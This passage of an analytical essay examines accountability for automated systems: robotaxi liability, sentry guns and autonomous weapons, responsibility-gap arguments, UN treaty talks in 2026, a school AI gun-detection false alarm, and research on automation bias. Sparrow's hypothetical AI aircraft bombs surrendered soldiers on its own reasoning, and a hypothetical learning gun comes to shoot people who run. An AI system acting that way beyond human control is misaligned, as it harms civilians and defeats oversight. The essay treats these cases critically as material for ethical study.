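They do less about the company's control of the evidence. In most American states, an injured pedestrian who sues the maker of a driverless car has to prove negligence or a defective product, which usually means paying experts to study software that the company regards as a trade secret. A new European directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive covers software, but it applies only to products that reach the market after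 9 December 2026.

Another solution would be to hold the company to the standard of a careful human driver, so that the victim would not have to explain what went wrong inside the computer. For the woman in San Francisco, a case over the first impact would still have been difficult, because Exponent thinks a human driver would have hit her too. A case over the dragging would have been simple, because Cruise's own experts had already written that an attentive driver would not have moved the car.

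## Sentry guns and autonomous weapons

Unlike a robotaxi, a sentry gun may be working as its makers intended when it injures someone. South Korea's SGR-A1, designed to guard the border with North Korea, is a machine gun fitted with cameras, software and a loudspeaker. Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University and unveiled it in 2006. People have argued ever since about whether it could fire without a soldier's approval.

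### How the SGR-A1 challenged people

The gun was meant for the edge of the Demilitarized Zone, a strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. According to press reports from the time, its cameras could detect a person four kilometres away by day and two kilometres at night, using infrared. The software detected and tracked human shapes but did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Nobody may enter the zone without permission, so the designers treated anyone approaching through it as an intruder.

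When someone came within about ten metres, the gun could demand a password and use voice recognition to check the answer. A wrong answer could lead to an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. The software could reportedly also recognise raised arms as surrender. These details come largely from the company's publicity, and no independent test seems to be public.

Unlike a spring gun, the SGR-A1 gives an intruder a chance to say a password or surrender. But a password only separates people who know it from people who don't. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences at night and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. He would not have known the password, so if an SGR-A1 set to fire by itself had been guarding that door, his life might have depended on thinking to raise his arms.

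It is unclear whether the SGR-A1 could be set to fire by itself. In 2007 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that the gun had an automatic mode, but quoted one of the gun's designers as saying that a human should make the final decision to shoot. In 2010, when the army was trying out the guns at the border, a Samsung Techwin spokesman told the US military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could not fire automatically at people they detected. The company may have removed the automatic mode by then, or the spokesman may have been describing how the army had set the guns up. There is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

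A sentry gun is partly automated if a soldier has to review and approve each shot, and fully automated if it can fire without that review. The same gun may switch between the two with a single software setting, which nobody could see by looking at the gun.

### What armies are known to have used

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon attacking people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described a 2020 offensive in which forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons the pursuing forces used. It said the autonomous weapons in the offensive were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

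There is good evidence that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya, but the evidence that they attacked autonomously is weaker, because the panel did not explain how it knew the drones' mode, and the manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator had to press a button before the drone would attack. The report does not establish that a drone selected and killed anyone by itself. A witness who sees a drone hit a truck can't tell whether a person chose the truck, and the attacking army is unlikely to publish its records.

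Claims about current practice are similarly hard to check. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that autonomous weapons are already a reality and are spreading fast. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, cites Ukraine as one place where armies are deploying them. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, is more cautious, citing activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely rolled out. These activists want a treaty and have little reason to play down the problem, so their statement that use is still limited is fairly credible.

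News reports often mention two other kinds of system alongside these drones. One is software that suggests targets to officers. Stop Killer Robots links this software to civilian harm in Gaza and Iran. It is partial automation if an officer examines each suggestion before an attack, though a hurried officer may approve nearly everything. The other is the automatic gun that warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. It can fire without human review, but it targets missiles and aircraft rather than individual people.

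### Who could be blamed for a machine's choice

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He was writing about learning machines in general, and his argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules by which it acts.
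3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control all these changes.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does as a result.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

The SGR-A1, as reporters described it, would not create this gap, because people had fixed its rules in advance, but a gun that learned might. Suppose soldiers cancel its alarms whenever it detects deer moving slowly through the grass. Over a winter, the software comes to treat slow movement as harmless and running as hostile. In spring it shoots a farmer running for shelter from a storm. Nobody programmed it to shoot people who run, and its operators may not have known it had learned to.

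Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should take the blame.

He first considers the programmer. If she warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it bought the machine. If the machine really makes its own choices, she is no more to blame for them than parents are for what their adult children do.

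The commander who sent the aircraft knew that it might do something wrong, and an army could decide to hold him responsible. Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more autonomous the aircraft is, because the commander would be blamed for decisions he did not control.

Sparrow argues that the machine itself can't be responsible for a crime, because responsibility requires being capable of being punished, and punishment requires the ability to suffer, which the machine lacks. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes choices that a commander can't fully control but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Because Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

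Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is autonomous enough to free humans from blame but not autonomous enough to take the blame itself. No weapon that any army is known to have used fits that description. If a drone that compares shapes with stored images mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, either the drone is defective or someone has used it where it could not work reliably. The drone has not decided to commit a crime, and Sparrow does not deny that people can be responsible in such cases.

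### Three replies and four gaps

The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders knowingly accept risks. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can have enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it without controlling each step. Commanders don't control their soldiers' every movement either. If an officer knows that a gun misclassifies one surrender in fifty and still switches it on where people are likely to surrender, it is hard to see a resulting death as nobody's fault.

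Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that some deaths caused by autonomous weapons might be nobody's fault. They compare these weapons to other engineered products, for which society decides how much risk of failure to tolerate. If the government sets a reasonable limit and the engineers meet it, a death within that limit may be a blameless accident, like the collapse of a properly built bridge in an exceptional storm.

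The reply about known risks is weaker in the farmer's case, because the commander may have known that the gun could learn something harmful without knowing that it would start shooting people who ran. If the army could have discovered this by testing the gun each month, whoever decided not to test it is to blame. That person might still escape criminal punishment, because the statute of the International Criminal Court ordinarily requires intent and knowledge, not just carelessness.

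In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, including demanding explanations, criticising conduct and requiring changes, which people can adapt to new machines. He thinks it is a mistake to look for someone who already has the property of being responsible. An army could, for example, require a named officer to approve each gun's settings and explain any shooting to an inquiry. This would help only if the officer could change the settings or refuse to deploy the gun. Otherwise the officer would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that others controlled.

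Another reply is strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons. The farmer's family would have to show that the army's gun shot him, but not why. Getting a state to pay would be difficult. US law, for example, excludes claims against the government that arise from combat during wartime, so Crootof's proposal would need new legislation or an international body able to hear claims.

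Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The distinction makes it easier to see how far each reply succeeds.

| Gap | What is missing | Reply that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Commanders accept known risks |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands what happened well enough to explain it to the people affected | Practices can adapt |
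| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to a court, a parliament or the public | Practices can adapt |
| Active responsibility | People who know and accept their duty to prevent harm beforehand | Liability without fault |

Liability without fault helps with active responsibility because a state that must pay for every wrongful shooting has a reason to test its guns and train its officers. It does little for culpability, since the state pays whether or not anyone did wrong. An inquiry can close the public accountability gap only if it can see the gun's records and publish its findings. Armies often resist this on grounds of secrecy.

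None of the replies shows that anyone is culpable for a death that nobody could have foreseen through careful testing. This remaining gap in responsibility is probably small for weapons with fixed rules and larger for weapons that keep learning. It also exists for older technology, since nobody is to blame if a well-maintained rifle explodes because of a flaw that no inspection could have found.

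### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to an autonomous gun that made no mistakes and fired only at people whom the laws of war allowed a soldier to shoot.

Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. He compares this with a trial, where a defendant is entitled to human judgement as well as a correct verdict. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states in 2013 to suspend work on such weapons. He argued that a machine, however accurate, violates the right to dignity of the person it kills, because it reduces them to data and denies them any chance to appeal to somebody's humanity.

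Lawful killing in war, however, often involves no such consideration. An artillery crew that fires at a trench fifteen kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it. If killing with the perfect gun violates dignity, killing with artillery seems to violate it too. Asaro could answer that somebody at least judged the trench worth attacking at that moment, whereas an officer who switched on a sentry gun in March has made no judgement about the man it shoots in June. That difference is real, but the officer did decide that the gun should shoot anyone who crossed the line, much as the artillery crew decided to kill anyone in the trench.

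The objection is stronger at close range, where a soldier can show mercy. George Orwell described having a clear shot at an enemy soldier during the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because he no longer saw the man as a fascist but as a fellow creature. The perfect gun would have fired, as the laws of war allowed.

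Replacing soldiers with sentry guns would therefore mean losing some acts of mercy, even if every shot were lawful. But other soldiers are less merciful than Orwell, and some kill people whom the law protects. If the guns would save many of those people, it would be hard to justify rejecting them to preserve occasional mercy towards enemy soldiers.

### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

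Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks armed robots might save lives. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge, which a robot doesn't need to have. A robot also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until a threat is certain, even if it is destroyed as a result. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians.

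Ronald Arkin proposes giving armed robots a program called an ethical governor, which would check each planned attack against rules based on the laws of war and block any that broke them. He claims only that such a robot might behave better than human soldiers, not that it would be perfect. He supports a moratorium until researchers can show this.

Arkin is right to compare the machine with real soldiers instead of ideal ones, but his governor can apply its rules only to what the sensors detect. A rule against shooting people who surrender would not have protected a defector at the border if the software had failed to recognise that he was surrendering. No published study seems to compare how many civilians autonomous and human-controlled weapons kill under similar conditions.

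Total civilian deaths also depend on how often armies use the weapons. If human-controlled strikes kill 10 civilians per 100 attacks and autonomous ones kill 5, switching to autonomous weapons halves the deaths only if the number of attacks stays the same. If an army attacked three times as often because attacks cost less and put none of its own soldiers at risk, it would kill 15 civilians for every 10 it killed before.

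Much of the benefit Arkin describes comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, which does not require full automation. A soldier who operates a sentry gun from a bunker is not in the intruder's line of fire, and so can wait before firing. Anger and prejudice might still affect that soldier's decision, so Arkin's argument still partly holds, but it applies mainly where no operator could respond in time.

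### Meaningful human control of a sentry gun

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

They call the first condition tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. If a fact would give a conscientious officer a reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire too.

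The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. This doesn't have to be the person who pulls the trigger, and having someone pull the trigger isn't enough if they don't understand what the system is showing them.

In automatic mode, the SGR-A1 would meet the tracking condition poorly. South Korea guards the border to stop attackers, and it has good reason to let defectors in. The gun would treat an attacker and a defector alike if neither gave the password or raised his arms. Checking for a rifle would not solve the problem, since a defecting soldier may be carrying one.

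A soldier watching through the gun's cameras could ask an approaching man what he wanted and listen to the answer. There would usually be time, because the gun can reportedly detect a person two kilometres away at night, and someone walking at five kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to cover that distance. Lack of time justifies an implanted defibrillator's automatic shock, but it is a poor reason for firing automatically at a single walker. It would be a better reason during a mass attack, when hundreds of soldiers might be approaching and the operators might have lost their connection to the guns.

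The tracing condition is easier to meet. An officer could choose the mode, know from tests how often the gun made mistakes, and accept responsibility for using it. The condition would fail if the manufacturer kept the test results secret, or if the only person involved was a conscript who had learned to press "approve" but not what the software tended to get wrong. The gun could also meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. If an officer knowingly switched on a gun that could not recognise defectors, the officer would clearly be to blame, but defectors would be in just as much danger.

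### What the draft treaty text covers

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if an operator set the target description beforehand.

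The group agreed on its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. An SGR-A1 with a working automatic mode would therefore fall under the definition even if the army never used that mode. The gun would fall outside the definition if the spokesman was right in 2010 that it could not fire by itself.

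The definition also exempts attacks on a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A sentry gun set to fire at "anyone who crosses this line" would not be exempt, because the system selects the targets within that category. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week, Ireland warned that the exception could become a loophole. An operator's judgement about a group of targets becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. For example, an ambulance crew may have replaced the formation that an officer identified three hours earlier.

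South Korea wanted the definition of autonomous weapons to mention lethal force. Panama objected to limiting it to weapons that kill, because the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death. A definition restricted to lethal force might exclude a sentry gun that fired only rubber bullets, although these can blind people.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should limit the kinds of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also make sure the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use. This last measure would address Matthias's problem directly, since it would stop a gun from learning by itself to shoot people who run. But France listed limits on such changes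 among the points missing from the final report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week.

The December draft said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must investigate possible violations of the laws of war. This is consistent with Sparrow's view that the machine can't take the blame, but it doesn't show that a particular person deserves it. The draft required only internal investigations, so a military inquiry could establish why a gun shot a farmer and never tell his family or the public, which would leave the public accountability gap open.

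In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that fire because of the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the ban would rule out the SGR-A1's automatic mode. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police might use them and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

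The final report did not include this ban. It also dropped a limit from earlier drafts that would have allowed autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature. A tank is always a military object, but a bus that carries troops in the morning may be taking children home by the afternoon, and a weapon launched against it might not detect the change.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

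In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Support had barely changed since the previous year, when the full Assembly adopted its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

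An Assembly vote can't bind states to a treaty, and the weapons convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked them to begin negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported this, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

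At the end of the talks on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to another AFP report, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A group of governmental experts will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker, according to Anews.

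Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws gave perhaps the fairest assessment, calling the result "disappointing but could have been much worse" in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

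The countries that resist binding rules had given their reasons in September. Russia said that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Like Arkin, it claimed that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. The United States said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. India worried about stigmatising the technology and obstructing legitimate research, and pointed out that countries face different threats.

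Austria replied, in effect, that the technology was developing too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Bangladesh argued that states should negotiate before military developments overtook the agreement they had reached. The ICRC thinks existing law needs strengthening because it doesn't specifically restrict autonomous weapons that target people.

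Russia is right that the laws of war already forbid shooting someone who has surrendered, whatever weapon is used. But those laws don't specify how reliably a gun must recognise surrender, or how long an army may leave it on unsupervised. If each state answers these questions for itself, one army could require a soldier to approve every shot while another left its guns unchecked for three months, and both could claim to be keeping humans in control. The American request for more time is reasonable for the technical questions, but it would be more convincing if the United States had agreed that the work should end in binding rules.

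States that want a treaty could try to go ahead without consensus. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the members, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, like the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums.

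A treaty of either kind would bind only the states that joined it. The mine ban has more than 160 members, and some countries outside it have largely stopped using mines. But the United States, Russia and both Koreas never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. South Korea still keeps mines along the border that the SGR-A1 was meant to guard.

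## A school gun alarm that people had checked

On 20 October 2025, people checked an alarm about a gun at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, and correctly cancelled it. Armed police still came and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a person to make a similar check of the target before a weapon fires.

### From the alert to the handcuffs

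Baltimore County Public Schools uses software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search camera images for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains what should happen when the software finds a possible gun. Trained staff in the school safety department review the image immediately, then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it, which ends the response. This is partial automation because a person decides whether to act on the software's alert.

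That evening Taki Allen was waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived.

Most of the times below come from the district. The entries marked "lawsuit" come from a complaint that the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on those claims.

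| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring team | Looked at the image and approved it (lawsuit) |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's system | Sent the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
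| 7:21 | The police | Dispatched officers (lawsuit) |
| 7:23 | The first officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says police detained all four but searched only one. The officers found no gun.

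The principal could act on a cancelled alert because the system had sent it to others besides the reviewers. Fifteen people received it, five from the school district and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, which describes a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The district says staff outside the safety department get these messages only for awareness. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal said she had tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

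Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. If her own account is true, she didn't override it, because she didn't know about it. Either way, the reviewers' decision had no effect on a phone call made outside the software.

The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. They might not have recognised the crisps in it, though the three reviewers had. The officers were also answering a report of a person with a weapon, although the software had flagged only a possible gun.

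### What the company, the district and the inspector general said

Shortly after the incident, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, she said that the software looks for certain features "and then humans have to verify them". When the students sued a year later, Omnilert apologised. It said that the incident should not have happened and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

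The two statements are consistent only if the design ends with the cancellation, which seems too narrow a definition. A warning system includes its messages, and this one sent an alarming picture to people who had no part in reviewing it, followed by a correction that was easy to miss. According to the complaint, the district had chosen to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's team approved an alert, so the company was not solely responsible for that arrangement.

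The inspector general reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the crisp packet. An Omnilert spokesperson had blamed the way the packet was lit and other problems with the image. If the inspector general is right, any student holding a phone at hip height might also set off an alarm.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers only the object and not the person's race or sex. As reported, this reasoning is weak, because software can treat groups differently without having any category for them, as Macnish's example of walking speeds showed. A better test would compare how often the software raises false alarms about Black and white students holding the same things in the same light. Even an unbiased alert would leave open the question Allen's grandfather asked, whether the principal would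 have reported the boys if they had been white.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. It still uses the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

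Omnilert's software has also missed a real gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. The system was running, but the gun was never visible to a camera it monitored. Human reviewers could not have helped, because they see only what the software flags. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports little or no real-world evidence that such software has prevented a shooting.

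### What review settled and what it left open

Human review helped most with the first of the five questions about accountability, who the author of the act was. Investigators could identify the people who cancelled the alert, the principal who reported it, the officer who phoned the precinct and the officers who used the handcuffs, without having to trace the decision back to a programmer's choice of threshold.

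It also helped answer the second and third questions, who must explain the act and who can question it. The inspector general could ask the principal what she had looked at and when she saw the cancellation. A computer log might show when she opened the message, but not whether she had read it. The district and the police also reviewed the incident with county councillor Julian Jones, who had demanded an explanation.

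The fourth question, who bears the consequences, is still open. Retraining is a mild consequence, and each participant can say somebody else was responsible. Omnilert said its involvement ended with the cancellation. The district had a protocol, the principal says she had not seen the message, and the officers were responding to a report of a weapon. The principal could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an alert system that others had arranged, although she chose to call an officer.

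The lawsuit may settle more of this. It accuses Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials of negligence and false imprisonment, among other things. The students want damages and a court order barring the schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. One of their lawyers said in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that they also want the school, the police and the company to acknowledge that what happened was unacceptable.

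The fifth question is whether the affected person could stop or correct the act in time, and review didn't help Allen do either. The reviewers had cleared him 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but he didn't know that anyone had suspected him. Once the police were pointing guns at him, reaching into his pocket for the packet to prove his innocence would have been dangerous, so his only safe choice was to obey.

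### Macnish's case for partial automation

Macnish would probably not see Kenwood as a reason to remove the reviewers. *Unblinking Eyes* favours partial automation because people and computers tend to fail in different ways. People get bored and can't watch everything. In 2007, eight operators in Glasgow were responsible for 420 monitors, so they had to choose where to look. A computer doesn't get bored, but it is much worse at interpreting what it detects.

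The operators' choices of whom to watch are also a problem. Macnish relies on Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who observed 25 camera operators at three British sites for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. The operators singled out people to watch 888 times. Teenagers were less than 15% of the population, but they made up 39% of the people watched and 65% of those watched for "no obvious reason". They accounted for only 18% of the resulting arrests. The operators also watched Black people and men disproportionately, and sometimes used racist language.

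Macnish is cautious about these figures because the study is old and covers a small number of operators. There may have been more teenagers in the areas the cameras covered. Some of the pattern also came from the operators' relationship with the local police. The figures are still enough to rule out that a human watcher is neutral by default.

Automation can preserve the same prejudice. Macnish imagines a town with 5,000 shoplifters, 2,000 of them teenagers. If camera operators dislike teenagers and mostly film them, a programmer who uses that footage will write software that recognises teenage shoplifters. The software would miss other shoplifters wherever it was used, including 3,000 in this town, and the resulting arrests would seem to confirm that teenagers were the problem.

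A reviewer might notice such a pattern and report it. But a reviewer with the same prejudice would find the software's choices reasonable, and one with a different prejudice might ignore a correct alert about a middle-aged man. Macnish still thinks partial automation leaves less room for prejudice, particularly if the operator sees only the cases the computer has flagged.

He also argues that early mistakes do little harm if later stages correct them. In his airport example, operators first look for suspicious people, then watch some of them for longer. Staff on the ground watch those who remain, interview some of them and arrest fewer still. A thousand innocent people might attract attention at the first stage and 500 at the second without knowing it.

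Baltimore County's protocol follows this plan, and its second stage worked. The mistake was to send the alert to people at the later stages before the reviewers had finished, because review can't protect anyone from alerts that bypass it.

Engel says the county has 12 false alarms a day, or about 4,400 a year. If reviewers wrongly passed only one in a thousand, the police would respond to about four false alarms a year, plus any that reached them by another route.

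Macnish also sees an advantage in false alarms. Operators who trust the computer too much may approve whatever it suggests, whereas those who know that 60% of its alerts are wrong have a reason to look carefully. This is plausible at 60%, but fewer than 1% of the alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police. Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers may then make the opposite mistake, so someone who has cancelled hundreds of alerts for crisp packets and phones might also cancel one for a gun. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

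### How far people defer to a machine

Three of the people who saw the Kenwood alert clearly used their own judgement, although the students' lawyer, Len Kamdang, says the case is about people who let AI replace theirs. In experiments, too, people sometimes defer to AI and sometimes don't, though some of the results are alarming.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a decision similar to a drone operator's. In two experiments with a total of 558 people, participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their answers. The advice was random, but participants changed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed with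 them. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

These participants were not soldiers, and no one died if they were wrong. They also had little evidence to rely on, since the images had disappeared, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser you believe is competent when you are unsure. The experiment is still worrying because the participants had already made their own judgments, usually correct ones, before the robot spoke.

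Training doesn't always remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The trial was small, used written cases, and had a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, but it suggests that a course like the one Baltimore County promised may not be enough.

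Experience helps people somewhat in catching a machine's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans and a suggested category for each that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%.

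How an organisation arranges the checking also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it, presumably because agreeing was less work. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

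People do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a recent national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them careful.

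That second result is relevant to the question Allen's grandfather raised. A false alert about a Black teenager might seem more believable to someone who already associates Black teenagers with guns. No one has shown that this happened at Kenwood, but a review of the software alone could not rule it out.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, while others required that officials have discretion or that their oversight be meaningful. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and may add their own prejudice.

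Green's second argument is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm politically easier to accept, because officials can say that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency can then use the software while the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green thinks this false reassurance can make such a rule worse than having no rule.

The Kenwood case partly supports him. Rogers answered criticism of the false alarm by pointing to the people who verify alerts. Parents would probably have been less willing to accept software that sent armed police to a school without review, especially if they knew that more than 99 in 100 alerts did not require police. The promise of review therefore helped make the software acceptable, but the inspector general could not verify that the district had trained its staff as it claimed.

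The best reply to Green is that even bad reviewers are worth having if they prevent more harm than they cause. If the county had used the same software without reviewers, every alert might have brought the police. Reviewers stopped nearly all of the thousands of false alerts, and the one at Kenwood became dangerous because somebody acted outside the review. A government that repealed its oversight rules might also keep its algorithms and dismiss the reviewers.

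Human review can also work well if someone tests the software and the reviewers together. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with screening in which software sorted the scans by risk, and usually one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists and almost the same rate of false positives.

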